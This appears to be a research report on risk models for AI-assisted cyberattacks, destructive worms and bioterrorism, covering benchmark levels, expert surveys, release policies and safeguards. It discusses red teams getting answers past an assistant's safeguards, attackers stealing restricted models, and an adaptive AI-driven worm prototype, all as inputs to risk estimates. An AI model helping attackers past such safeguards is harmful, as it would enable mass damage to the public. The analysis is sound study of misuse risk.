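The simulated experts argued that current AI tools might slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. Small losses compound, so if AI makes each of four factors 10% worse for the attacker, harm falls by about a third. This could happen to attackers who trust a tool too much. But an elite state unit that finds AI unhelpful can stop using it, so a large and lasting fall in harm is hard to believe. The simulated experts conceded that such a unit could probably limit the problem.

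The other cause is that, as mentioned earlier, the simulated experts tend to replace a long upper tail with a narrow range. An invented example shows how much this matters. It models damage per attack, again with PERT distributions.

| | Lowest | Best guess | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $0 | $1 million | $8 million | $2 million |
| With AI, narrow range | $0.6 million | $1.2 million | $1.8 million | $1.2 million |
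| With AI, baseline curve scaled up by 20% | $0 | $1.2 million | $9.6 million | $2.4 million |

In the second row, the expert thinks AI makes attacks 20% more damaging, but the mean falls by 40% because the model no longer includes the expensive attacks. Nobody gave a reason why AI would prevent them. If the means of two factors each fell by 40%, their product would fall by 64%.

Something like this probably happened in the large-firm scenario. There, late-2025 AI slightly increases the number of successful attacks, so total harm can fall only if the estimated damage per attack drops. In the espionage scenario, all four factors fall.

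The same problem probably makes the estimated increases too small in the data-theft, password-selling and website-flooding scenarios. SaferAI found that it lowered individual factors in all three, though gains in other factors outweighed this. SaferAI advises against using its exact numbers for decisions, but considers them useful for relative comparisons, such as deciding which risks to tackle first. This seems too optimistic, because the error is largest where the baseline is most skewed, so it can change the ranking of the scenarios as well as their estimated risks. Asking experts how many times larger a factor becomes with AI, and then scaling the whole baseline curve by that number, would avoid the problem.

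### Which column describes AI now?

SaferAI based its level for "current" AI in October 2025 on one score from each of its two benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55% of the 37 tasks Anthropic ran from Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles, and OpenAI's o3 had found 12.5% of the real software flaws in BountyBench.

The BountyBench level was unreliable from the start. The risk models assume that an AI can solve every task up to its level, but the five tasks that o3 solved ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113. SaferAI set the level at the 14th task because the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including the 15th would take the total past 113. The model therefore treats o3 as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of them, with three tries at each task. The public results also left out newer AI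 models, which SaferAI thought would make its level too low.

The human panel had seen only five of the tasks, so SaferAI used a nearby one for its estimates. SaferAI's appendix lists that task as 13th in one place and 16th in another. If 16th is right, the human experts' figure for "current" AI is based on a stronger AI than the simulated experts' figure, which could explain a little of the gap between the two figures.

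Claude Mythos Preview scored 100% on Cybench in April 2026, according to R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured*, so the benchmark can no longer measure progress. For the factors that depend on Cybench, the column for an AI that solves every task now applies to frontier models.

BountyBench is harder to judge, because no newer score on its flaw-finding tasks seems to be public. The database in Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* covers ten AI agents, the same number as the original study. This gap matters more than the perfect score on Cybench, because nearly all the difference between the small-firm model's two AI columns depends on BountyBench. In that model, Cybench determines the values for spreading through the network, encrypting files, getting paid and the damage done, while BountyBench determines the number of groups, their attempts and three early steps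 of the attack. Moving only the Cybench factors to their top level raises the hand-calculated damage from $258 million to about $277 million, while moving only the BountyBench factors raises it to about $544 million.

Other evidence suggests that the best AI is now much closer to the top column on BountyBench too. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, perhaps as good as an elite security researcher, and that earlier models were already very good at it. The leading model scored 80% in November 2026 on Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), a newer test of finding and patching security bugs. These tasks differ from BountyBench's, so the scores don't convert into a level in SaferAI's models, but o3's 12.5% clearly no longer describes the best AI.

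The models' scale puts an AI that only just solves the hardest puzzle at the same top level as one that could run a whole attack by itself. Harder tests do show differences. On CyScenarioBench, where an AI must complete a task from beginning to end, Epoch AI lists scores of 17% for Claude Opus 4.8, 29% for Mythos Preview and 37% for Mythos 5. SaferAI's models would put Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 at the same level on every factor that depends on Cybench.

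Switching to a harder benchmark may not help for long. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests AI on simulated computer networks that take many steps to break into. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that one model has completed all of these tests too. Each new benchmark also requires another round of expert elicitation.

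## How much damage could AI-assisted computer worms add?

Most of SaferAI's nine models cover crimes that happen many times a year, while Halstead and Righetti, at GovAI, modelled a single rare and severe event. In their scenario, somebody releases a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) that encrypts or wipes the data on a huge number of machines. They estimate that if AI became good enough at one particular task, it would add roughly $1–10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first such attack.

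The task is to develop an "elite exploit", meaning one that gives an attacker extensive remote control of a computer, requires no mistake by its user, and works on software running on more than ten million machines.

### The leak of 2017

The argument that elite exploits are the bottleneck rests mainly on one episode. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency, including several elite exploits. One of these had taken the agency's analysts nearly a year to develop. Four weeks after the leak, North Korea used it in the WannaCry worm, and by the end of June Russia had used it in the NotPetya worm. The dataset that Halstead and Righetti rely on contains no other major worm after 2008. They treat the leak as a natural experiment, in which attackers suddenly gained one scarce resource and destructive worms followed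 within three months.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected huge numbers of computers. Software companies improved their security, partly in response, and individuals stopped releasing such worms. Brokers now pay $1–7 million for an elite exploit, a price that would collapse if tens of thousands of lone hackers could make one.

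Anyone could download the leaked tools, but both of the destructive worms came from states. Halstead and Righetti think it very likely that some individuals would launch a destructive worm if they could, yet none did. One unidentified author built a worm from seven of the leaked tools within about a month, but it carried nothing destructive, and the author withdrew it after press attention. Microsoft had released a fix in March, so the opportunity lasted only about three months. Still, the remaining work was probably too hard for most individuals to finish in that time, and North Korea's version was full of errors.

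The leak is therefore fairly good evidence that states were short of elite exploits, or at least unwilling to use up their own, which they may have been saving for espionage. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if AI gave such exploits to individuals, which is the case the model covers. Halstead and Righetti accept that the rest of the work could still hold individuals back, but they expect an AI that is good at developing exploits to be good at writing worms too.

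### Capability, willingness and damage

The model compares two scenarios. In the baseline, AI improves no further. In the other, a study at the end of 2025 finds that the best AI enables 25% of moderately skilled individual hackers to develop elite exploits in three months of full-time work. Halstead and Righetti assume that anyone can download this AI and that it has no safeguards. They also leave out any help it gives to defenders.

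They sort attackers into five classes based on the RAND scale. For each class, the chance of an attack in a given year is

p = capability × willingness

and the expected damage from the first attack by anyone is

[1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)] × damage per attack

Capability is the chance that a member of the class can make an elite exploit and do everything else a worm requires. Willingness is the chance that at least one member would launch a worm if able to. The model covers only the first attack because the reaction to it is hard to predict. The attack might lead to better security or to imitators.

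In the next table, each cell gives Halstead and Righetti's own baseline estimate, then the median expert's, then the median superforecaster's.

| Class | Estimated number | Can make an elite exploit | Can do the rest | At least one is willing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | 1 million | 0 / 0 / 0% | 1 / 0 / 1% | 99 / 90 / 99% |
| Individual professionals | 10,000–100,000 | 0.1 / 0 / 0.5% | 8 / 0 / 7% | 85 / 85 / 99% |
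| Teams of ten | 100–1,000 | 6 / 1 / 25% | 33 / 5 / 50% | 4 / 60 / 90% |
| Mid-level states | 10–50 | 33 / 27 / 70% | 100 / 55 / 95% | 4 / 57 / 18% |
| Top states | 5 | 95 / 94 / 95% | 100 / 98 / 99% | 3 / 35 / 5% |

The expert figures come from only four people. The survey ran in the summer of 2025 and again the following winter, and these estimates are from the second wave. Thirteen superforecasters answered each time, but the number of experts fell from eight to four. Halstead and Righetti recruited experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the report.

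Multiplying the medians by hand gives a baseline chance of a major worm of about 4% a year on Halstead and Righetti's figures, 38% on the experts' and 26% on the superforecasters'. The three groups roughly agree about what most attackers can do, partly because Halstead and Righetti moved their own estimates towards the survey's where the evidence was ambiguous. They disagree mainly about who would want to release a worm.

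Halstead and Righetti think that criminal groups and states have good reasons not to release worms that spread widely. Such a worm attracts police attention in every country it reaches, and in 2008 one criminal group built a worm that spread so widely that the group never dared to use it for a significant attack. Russia's NotPetya worm also damaged Russian companies. North Korea's WannaCry worm brought in only about $250,000 in ransom, whereas the country recently stole up to $1.5 billion from a single cryptocurrency exchange. The respondents may have weighed these points differently, since Halstead and Righetti removed their own estimates and rationales from the briefing to avoid influencing the answers.

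The groups also attribute the risk to different attackers. In the hand calculation, top states account for about two-thirds of the baseline risk in Halstead and Righetti's estimates and four-fifths in the experts', but only a sixth in the superforecasters'. The superforecasters attribute most of the baseline risk to teams of ten and mid-level states. Halstead and Righetti report that the groups disagree especially strongly about the source of the damage once AI meets the condition. The source matters when choosing a safeguard, because one that stops individuals may do little against a state.

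Taken literally, the condition adds little. If a quarter of individual professionals can make the exploit and 8% can do the rest, 2% can do both. Multiplying by 85% for willingness gives 1.7% a year, which raises Halstead and Righetti's total from about 4% to 6%. With the experts' figures, the condition adds nothing, because their median for the rest of the work rounds to zero.

The risk would rise more only if the AI also helped with the other tasks or helped the other classes, and it would probably do both. Suppose (these values are invented) that it also enabled 90% of teams of ten and all mid-level states to make the exploit, and that it raised individual professionals' chance of doing the rest from 8% to 40%. The total would then be about 16%, nearly four times the baseline. So a developer who tested a model only for exploits would miss a good part of what determines the risk.

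The model can also understate the risk from large classes of people. It treats all members of a class as equally capable, so it turns "2% of them can do it" into a 2% chance that they all can. An 85% chance that at least one person is willing corresponds to about two willing people on average. If two people are willing and each has a 2% chance of being able, the risk is about 4%. With 200 willing people, the risk would be 98%, but the model would still give 2% because the probability that someone is willing cannot exceed 100%. Halstead and Righetti say that a separate factor for the number of actors might have been better. They count only four to nine destructively motivated worms by individuals between 1998 and 2005, when worms were much easier to make, which suggests that the number of willing people is closer to two than to 200.

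Halstead and Righetti estimated the damage themselves instead of asking the respondents. They put NotPetya at about $10 billion, relying mostly on an academic study that found $1.8 billion of losses at eight companies and $7.3 billion of lost revenue further down their supply chains. They put WannaCry at $1–4 billion.

WannaCry and NotPetya could both have done far more damage. WannaCry had a built-in off switch, which a researcher triggered after about seven hours, and Russia aimed NotPetya at Ukraine. Scaling up NotPetya's reported effects on Ukraine to the whole world gives estimates from $25 billion (the cost of replacing one computer in twenty) to $408 billion (a loss of 0.5% of global output). The insurer Lloyd's modelled similar scenarios and estimated $85–193 billion. Security has improved since 2017, and Halstead and Righetti estimated that a worm today would cause $10–150 billion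 in damage.

However, their report is inconsistent about the lower end and gives a range of $1–150 billion for the calculations that use the survey's answers. If both are 90% ranges of log-normal distributions, the median worm costs $39 billion under the first range and $12 billion under the second.

### Three estimates side by side

Halstead and Righetti compare the model with the historical record and with the first wave of the survey, in which people estimated the risk for 2026 without breaking it into factors.

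| Estimate | No further AI progress | AI meets the condition | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| History: worms costing at least $1 billion | 13% a year, about $1 billion a year | | |
| Model: first major worm | | adds $1–10 billion a year | |
| Survey: chance of a $10 billion worm, median expert | about 12% | 41% | 3.5 |
| Same, median superforecaster | about 5% | 15% | 3 |
| Survey: damage from all such worms, median expert | $15 billion | $67 billion | 4.5 |
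| Same, median superforecaster | $10 billion | $33 billion | 3.3 |

Two such worms have appeared since 2009, causing about $11 billion in total damage. An estimate based on this record is very imprecise. If worms occur at random at a constant rate, two in 16 years is compatible with anything from one every 45 years to one every two and a half years (a 90% interval). The two worms also weren't independent, since both used tools from the same leak, and NotPetya alone caused about $10 billion of the damage.

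The model's baseline fits this record only loosely. The hand-calculated chances of 4%, 38% and 26% lie on both sides of 13%. The chances for experts and superforecasters are also several times higher than the 12% and 5% those groups gave when asked directly. The direct question was slightly different, since it required at least $10 billion of damage, and half of the experts had dropped out between the waves. Still, a gap this large suggests that at least one of the two ways of asking gives poor answers.

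Halstead and Righetti reject the survey's baseline totals of $10 billion and $15 billion a year as implausible. These totals are about ten times the historical average, and smaller worms can't explain the difference. Because worms spread exponentially, the few largest should cause most of the damage, and the historical estimate already counts those.

The way the survey calculated these totals may explain part of the excess. Respondents gave probabilities for different ranges of damage, and Halstead and Righetti multiplied each probability by the damage and added up the results. Respondents could then adjust the total. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, and the median expert gave almost the same. That answer alone adds between $1 billion and $10 billion a year, so it could account for much of the total, even though the range starts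 well above $150 billion, Halstead and Righetti's rough upper limit for a worm today. Few people can reliably tell a chance of one in a thousand from one in ten thousand, and here that difference changes the calculated total by $0.9 billion to $9 billion a year.

The survey's four ratios all fall between 3 and 4.5, agreeing much more closely than its levels do. This agreement is informative because people who disagree about how common worms are can still agree that a lack of elite exploits holds attackers back. If they are right, developers have good reason to test for the ability to produce such exploits. But the four ratios aren't independent evidence, because the same small group answered both questions after reading the same 16-page briefing, an abridged draft of Halstead and Righetti's report. Some respondents also took the condition as a sign that more skilled attackers would have become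 more capable too, so the ratios don't isolate the effect of giving exploits to individuals.

A ratio is also not enough for deciding whether to release an AI model, because the added damage depends on the baseline too. The median expert's totals in the survey imply that AI would add $52 billion a year, and the median superforecaster's imply $23 billion. Both are well above the risk model's $1–10 billion. Applying the survey's ratios to the historical baseline of $1 billion gives $2–3.5 billion. That is perhaps the most defensible figure, though it depends heavily on what NotPetya happened to cost.

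### Has AI met the condition?

Halstead and Righetti find it hard to rule out that a freely downloadable version of Claude Mythos would meet their condition. When they finished their report, they did not think AI had met it, mainly because Anthropic had not released a version of Mythos without strong cyber safeguards and had at first given access only to about 150 vetted organisations that defend computer systems. That reason concerns access to the model, but the condition is defined by what a study of moderately skilled hackers would find, and free release is a separate assumption.

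The evidence on ability comes closer to meeting Halstead and Righetti's condition. Anthropic reported that Mythos had developed powerful exploits with many, but not all, of the features of an elite exploit. The nearest worked only on software that runs on too few machines to qualify. Anthropic's own specialists obtained these results with very large computing budgets, so the results are weak evidence of what a lone hacker could do in three months. Halstead and Righetti cite no trial of the kind their condition describes, and say they have not examined Mythos in depth.

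Their assessment covers the April 2026 preview. Mythos 5 has since scored higher on the end-to-end test described in the previous section, so the gap in ability has probably narrowed. The biggest remaining uncertainties are how much of this ability a moderately skilled person could use and when such a person could get an equally capable model without safeguards.

AI may also let worms spread without elite exploits. The GovAI model leaves out worms that use AI to change their behaviour after release. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a prototype of one. The prototype generates a new attack plan for each computer it targets, and runs freely downloadable language models on the machines it has taken over. Fixing a single flaw, which would have stopped a worm like WannaCry from spreading, would not necessarily stop this one.

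Halstead and Righetti had said that self-changing worms, and worms that combine many weaker exploits, might call for a different capability threshold, possibly one that AI would reach sooner. If such worms became practical, the risk could rise a great deal while the GovAI condition was still unmet. The prototype is only limited evidence that they will become practical because, as Scientific American reported, its makers built it in an isolated virtual environment, where it faced none of the defenders who would try to stop a real outbreak.

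## How do safeguards and defences change the estimates?

The worm estimates are for an AI that anyone can download and that has no safeguards, and in SaferAI's nine cyber models every attacker also has unrestricted access. In practice, developers refuse dangerous requests and restrict who can use their strongest models. Governments, companies and software makers also try to stop attacks, whether or not the attackers use AI. A risk model can include all of these protections, but how much each one changes the estimate depends on which factor it affects.

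Refusals, filters and identity checks reduce the share of attackers who get useful help from AI. Fixing software and screening synthetic DNA orders make some step of an attack less likely to succeed, whether or not the attacker uses AI. Offline backups and vaccines reduce the damage from successful attacks.

Detection can enter a model in more than one place. Suppose a ransomware group would make 200 attempts a year, but the police have a 1% chance of closing it down after each one. Detection then reduces the average number of attempts to about 87 a year, while each attempt remains about as likely to succeed. A lone bioterrorist probably makes only one attempt, so detection lowers the chance of completing it. Righetti's factor for obstacles outside the laboratory already includes avoiding the police.

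### The access factor

The simplest way to model safeguards on AI is with an access factor, g, the share of attackers who get the AI's help despite the safeguards. If those attackers are typical of the rest,

risk with safeguards = baseline + g × (risk with AI − baseline)

Only the risk that AI adds should be multiplied by g, because attackers who can't use the AI can still attack without it. In the hand calculation from Righetti's figures, the annual chance of an epidemic is 0.17% at baseline and 1.4% with AI. If g were 10%, the formula would give 0.29%. Multiplying the whole 1.4% by g would give 0.14%, which is wrong because it is lower than the risk without AI.

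The next table applies the formula to that calculation and to the one for ransomware against small firms. It compares safeguards that keep the AI from 80% of attackers with a defence that halves every attacker's chance of success. (Both effects are invented.)

| | Ransomware against small firms, damage per year | Epidemic caused by a lone attacker, chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $104 million | 0.17% |
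| AI, no added protection | $258 million | 1.4% |
| AI, safeguards stop 80% of attackers from using it | $135 million | 0.42% |
| AI, defence halves everyone's chance of success | $129 million | 0.70% |

Safeguards do much better than defences against the epidemic, where AI accounts for most of the risk. Against ransomware, the defence does slightly better because it also prevents attacks that don't involve AI. It lowers the ransomware baseline to $52 million, and AI adds another $77 million. Under the safeguards, AI adds only $31 million, so they look better if we count only marginal risk, even though firms lose more money in total.

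Jackson and colleagues point out that two models can give different estimates of annual damage and still show the same intervention to be the most effective, and they regard this as a good sign. But the models would also need to give roughly similar estimates of the risk with AI relative to the baseline, at least when the choice is between safeguards on AI and defences that also work against people who don't use AI.

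The formula's assumption that attackers with access are typical is doubtful, because people who get past a safeguard are probably more skilled or more patient than those who don't. If 20% of ransomware groups got access but would have caused 60% of the added damage, g should be 60%, and the total would be $196 million instead of $135 million.

SaferAI leaves the factor out, which amounts to setting g at 100%, because it assumes that determined attackers will get access. This puts its estimates at the high end on this point. Its models also give the same risk for two AI systems with the same benchmark scores, even if one has strong safeguards and the other has none, so a developer can't use them to estimate how much a safeguard reduces risk. Assuming that attackers will get access is reasonable for any capability that a freely downloadable model already has, since nobody can take that model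 back. For a capability that only the newest restricted models have, g could be well below 100%, but perhaps only until somebody releases an equally capable model without safeguards.

### Measuring the effort that safeguards demand

An access factor treats every attacker as either having the AI or not having it, but safeguards often only slow attackers down, and some attackers give up. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could measure this delay and use it to estimate risk. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.) The hypothetical developer in the paper has an AI assistant that, without safeguards, could help novices cause large-scale harm. The paper defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000.

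The developer first asks experts to write a set of requests that represents the help an attacker would want. A red team, paid to look for weaknesses, then tries to get useful answers from the protected assistant. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected assistant's answer), then plots a curve for each tester of the number of requests answered against the time spent. Banning testers' accounts would disrupt the test, so the developer adds a time penalty instead and estimates its size separately.

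The risk model needs two more things from experts: how long attackers are willing to keep going, and p(t), the chance of success for an attacker who puts in time t. Expected annual harm is then

attempts per year × harm per success × average of p(t) over all attackers

Safeguards change p(t). Suppose an attacker with an unprotected assistant makes Q requests a day, so r requests take r/Q days. If getting those r requests past the safeguards takes a further E(r) days, then

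p(r/Q + E(r)) with safeguards = p(r/Q) without safeguards

An attacker slowed by safeguards reaches the same chance of success, but later. In the invented example below, each month of work with an unprotected assistant adds two percentage points to an attacker's chance of success. One set of safeguards doubles the time the work takes, and a stronger set multiplies it by five.

| Time the attacker puts in | Share of attackers | No AI | AI, no safeguards | Time doubled | Time multiplied by five |
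|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 2% | 1% | 0.4% |
| 3 months | 30% | 1% | 6% | 3% | 1.2% |
| 6 months | 10% | 4% | 12% | 6% | 2.4% |
| **Average chance of success** | | **0.7%** | **4.2%** | **2.1%** | **0.84%** |

Doubling the time halves the average chance of success and removes 60% of what AI added.

The last column shows a problem with the formula. An attacker who puts in six months has a 2.4% chance of success with the heavily protected AI and a 4% chance without AI, so a sensible attacker would stop using the AI. Clymer and colleagues assume that attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false but say that all of them can be made conservative. This assumption needs correcting when safeguards are strong. If each attacker uses whichever method works better, the average in the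 last column rises to 1.0%, and AI adds 0.3 percentage points instead of 0.14.

Clymer and colleagues also use the model to decide how quickly a developer must react. The developer keeps testing after release and has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access if the estimated risk is heading above the limit. To check that a month is soon enough, they simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because attackers need time to make use of the AI. Clymer and colleagues say this kind of argument is hard to make for attacks that need only a few requests, and they leave attacks that take only a few days as an open question.

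This method replaces a guess about access with a measurement, which seems a real advance. The rest of the model still depends largely on expert judgement, and Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The results depend heavily on how long attackers persist. If every attacker in the example put in six months, the safeguards that double the time would leave a 6% chance of success, nearly three times the 2.1% in the table. The model also holds the number of attempts fixed, so it leaves out any new attackers AI might attract and anyone safeguards might deter from starting. And because it represents safeguards only as lost time, it omits the added benefit of reporting a user to the police, which might end the attempt.

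### Defences as variables

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes a Bayesian network with separate nodes (variables) for attackers' abilities and for defences. The paper's sample threshold concerns AI that changes how attackers work, either faster than defenders can prevent attacks and recover from them, or so suddenly that it transforms the threat. The paper divides this into six areas and develops one, social engineering, through a case study of phishing (messages that trick people into giving away information or access).

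The nodes for phishing include how credible the messages are, how well the AI writes, who the attackers are, what share of messages the defences detect and how fast defenders adapt. For example, an arrow could run from detection to the volume of phishing, because better detection might make a large increase less likely.

The case study lists evidence on both attack and defence. In an experiment by Heiding and colleagues, 54% of people clicked on a link in messages from a fully automated AI system, about the same as for messages by human experts and far more than the 12% for ordinary phishing. The same study found that an AI model could detect 97.25% of phishing messages with no false alarms. If everybody had a filter that good, and the messages it missed were no more persuasive than the others, only about 1.5% of recipients would click (54% × 2.75%). If only 30% of people had the filter,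 about 38% of recipients would click. The share of people who use a defence can therefore matter more than its accuracy in a test, so the paper calls for realistic estimates of what defences cost and how likely organisations are to apply them properly.

Other evidence is harder to use. One industry group counted 311% more phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025 than in the same quarter of 2020, but that doesn't show how much of the rise came from AI. The paper also warns that industry reports may exaggerate threats to increase demand for security products.

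The network has a final node for the threshold, which turns such evidence into a decision and has states such as "Low", "Medium", "High" and "Intolerable". A conditional table gives the probability of each of these states for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it. The paper offers its case study as an illustration of the method, not an estimate of phishing risk, so the numbers in this small table are invented. In this example, only two nodes point to the threshold.

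| AI's phishing messages | Filters | Chance that the risk is "Intolerable" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Strong | 1% |
| Ordinary | Weak | 5% |
| As good as an expert's | Strong | 10% |
| As good as an expert's | Weak | 40% |

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the AI writes as well as an expert and, independently, a 30% chance that filters are weak. Weighting the four rows by their probabilities gives an 11% chance that the risk is intolerable. If a test shows that the AI writes as well as an expert, the first two rows drop out and the figure rises to 19%. If defenders then make sure that filters are strong, the figure falls to 10%. A developer that had agreed to act at 15% would have to delay release after the test but could go ahead once strong filters were in place.

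The network also supports reasoning from outcomes back to causes. Learning before the test that the risk was intolerable would raise the probability that filters were weak from 30% to 64%. The paper suggests using this reasoning to find the combinations of events most likely to push a risk over the threshold.

People have to choose both the 15% limit and the meaning of "Intolerable", because the network doesn't determine either. The paper describes defining intolerable risk as a societal question rather than a statistical one.

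Jackson and colleagues note that a standard Bayesian network can't contain loops. Attackers change their messages when filters improve, and defenders then change their filters, but the network's arrows can represent only one of these influences. A modeller can represent both by giving each month its own copy of the nodes, so that this month's attacks affect next month's defences, but each copy requires more probabilities.

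The conditional tables are already a problem without the extra copies, because they grow exponentially with the number of parents a node has (the nodes pointing to it). If every node has four states, a node with two parents needs a table of 16 rows. Each row takes three numbers, since the fourth follows from the others, so the table needs 48 numbers. With six parents, it needs 4,096 rows and 12,288 numbers. SaferAI's human experts each made only 50 estimates per round.

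One remedy is to group the parents. If three nodes about attackers feed into a single "quality of attack" node, and three about defenders feed into a "quality of defence" node, the three resulting tables need only 432 numbers in total. But the network can no longer represent a defence that works well against one kind of attack and badly against another, which is often what a defender wants to know about.

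### What forecasters expect protection to achieve

Researchers can avoid the tables by asking people directly how much a policy would reduce the risk. In the bioterrorism survey by Williams and colleagues, the median expert estimate of the annual risk rose from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI could match top virologists. With safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, the median estimate fell to 0.4%.

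The reduction is about nine-tenths the size of AI's effect, but some of it may come from the original 0.3%, because screening also obstructs attackers who don't use AI. If the measures would have cut that figure to 0.1% in a world without AI, AI would still be adding 0.3 percentage points. The combined estimate also doesn't show how much each measure contributes, although different people would have to carry them out and pay for them.

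Halstead and Righetti asked about two policies for an AI that meets their condition on elite exploits. Respondents compared each with free release of the model without safeguards.

- **Restricted access.** The developer keeps the model on its own computers, trains it to refuse requests for exploits, and protects it well enough to stop moderately determined individual hackers from stealing it.
- **A head start for defenders.** Four large software companies and three vetted organisations that search for software flaws get an unrestricted version for four months, while the public gets the restricted one. Then anyone can download the unrestricted model.

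The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought that either policy would reduce the risk of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage. Respondents disagreed widely about how much, and some expected only a small effect.

The respondents' reasons are more useful than the medians. Respondents generally thought that restricted access would most affect the least skilled attackers, and many worried that sophisticated groups would steal the model and sell exploits to others. If so, the value of the policy depends heavily on who would release a worm, which respondents disagreed about. Restricted access also makes it harder for defenders to use the AI to find and fix flaws in their own systems, a drawback that a simple access factor leaves out.

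Many respondents doubted that four months would be long enough for defenders, who have a great deal of software to check. Halstead and Righetti's figures support this doubt, since they think it could plausibly take between two weeks and three months after release for 90% of the fixes for widely used software to be in place. If installation takes three months, software companies have only one month of the four to find the flaws and write the fixes. Publishing a fix could also put everyone who hasn't installed it at risk almost immediately, because Claude Mythos can, according to Anthropic, turn newly disclosed flaws into working exploits within hours.

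Some respondents argued that releasing the model after four months would cancel much of the benefit. Yet a delay can reduce the risk in a given year even if defenders achieve nothing. If respondents were thinking about 2026 as a whole, as in the survey's main question, keeping the unrestricted model from the public for four months could by itself remove up to a third of the risk AI added that year. A low estimate of risk under this policy may therefore reflect the delay itself rather than confidence in the defenders.

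Halstead and Righetti are unsure which policy is best. They expect better AI to increase the risk from worms for two weeks to three months after release, while people install fixes, unless governments or companies speed this up. Defenders might start to benefit after six to twelve months, as software that its makers have tested with AI replaces older versions.

### From opinion to measurement

All these survey results are the opinions of informed people who gave reasons. They are probably better than a modeller's unaided guess, but nobody had observed the policies working against an AI with the abilities described. Only 21 people answered the worm survey's questions on release policies.

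Measurements could replace several of the opinions. Red-team tests of the kind Clymer and colleagues describe would show how long a safeguard delays an attacker. Authorised test orders would show what share of dangerous DNA orders suppliers stop. Software companies could publish how quickly users install fixes, since Halstead and Righetti found little recent data. Researchers could also give two teams the same AI and software, and count the flaws that both find. A head start helps much more if attackers and defenders tend to find the same flaws.

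A trial could compare novices using an AI with safeguards to novices using one without them, but it would need to be large. The laboratory trial with 153 novices was too small to show whether AI without the usual safeguards helped at all, so a trial of that size would have little chance of detecting whether safeguards reduced that help.

The hardest quantity to measure is how soon attackers give up, and red teams can't test it because their members are paid to keep going. Righetti estimated that the number of people still working halves each time the required effort doubles. If so, a safeguard that doubles the total effort would stop about half of the attackers who would otherwise have finished, and one that quadruples it would stop three-quarters.

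## How much do the answers change when the assumptions change?

Many inputs to these models are judgements, and different judgements give different answers. Sensitivity analysis measures this effect by changing a model's inputs or structure and recalculating the result.

In GovAI's model of bioterrorism, which is simple enough to recalculate by hand, the annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.17% to 1.4% when AI meets Righetti's conditions. The proposed trial would measure only one cause of this rise, the gain in science graduates' laboratory success. Righetti also assumed knock-on effects on the other two groups' laboratory success and on people's willingness to attack.

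| What changes from the baseline | Chance of an epidemic per year | Multiple of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.17% | 1 |
| Graduates' laboratory success only, from 1% to 11% | 0.57% | 3.3 |
| Laboratory success in all three groups | 0.81% | 4.7 |
| Laboratory success in all three groups, and willingness | 1.4% | 7.9 |
| Everything except graduates' laboratory success | 0.58% | 3.4 |

The full rise is 1.2 percentage points. Graduates' laboratory success and the assumed knock-on effects each add 0.4 points on their own. The remaining 0.4 appears only when both happen, because the newly capable graduates are then also twice as willing. So two-thirds of the rise depends on effects that the trial wouldn't measure.

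These assumptions are reasonable, but the doubling of willingness is a round number that isn't based on data. The risk with AI would be 0.8% if willingness didn't change and 3.1% if it rose fivefold.

Righetti ran similar tests on the simulated version of the model, starting from the baseline median of 2,000 deaths a year. Raising only graduates' laboratory success to 10% left the median below 10,000. Raising only their willingness to one in a million per year, over 30 times the baseline, left it below 33,000. Raising both took it above 100,000, whereas adding the two separate effects would have given less than 41,000. Righetti warns that an assessor who misses such interactions could greatly underestimate the risk. Because the model multiplies these inputs, a bad guess about willingness can also inflate an estimate based on a good trial.

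### One factor at a time

Another test moves one factor from the bottom to the top of Righetti's 90% range and holds the others fixed. The "ratio" is the risk with AI divided by the risk without it. Each cell gives the figure for the bottom of the range first, then the figure for the top.

| Factor moved | Range | Annual risk without AI | Annual risk with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.17% | 1.4% | 7.9 |
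| Graduates able to do the laboratory work unaided (AI adds ten points) | 0.1%, 4% | 0.14%, 0.29% | 1.3%, 1.6% | 9.5, 5.5 |
| Number of graduates | 10 million, 40 million | 0.15%, 0.21% | 0.94%, 2.2% | 6.1, 10.6 |
| Chance that a release causes an epidemic | 10%, 40% | 0.09%, 0.35% | 0.69%, 2.8% | 7.9, 7.9 |
| People without doctorates who get past other obstacles | 10%, 70% | 0.14%, 0.23% | 0.59%, 2.6% | 4.3, 11.4 |
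| People with doctorates who would try, per million | 0.03, 3 | 0.06%, 1.3% | 1.2%, 3.5% | 17.9, 2.8 |
| Graduates who would try, per million (doubled with AI) | 0.003, 0.3 | 0.14%, 0.53% | 0.59%, 9.2% | 4.3, 17.4 |

Without AI, the risk depends most on how many people with doctorates would try. Righetti attributes the model's wide ranges mainly to this factor and the size of the worst epidemics. With AI, graduates' willingness to try matters more, and varying it across its range changes the risk about 16-fold. The share of graduates who can already do the laboratory work then hardly matters, because AI adds ten percentage points to that share whatever its starting value.

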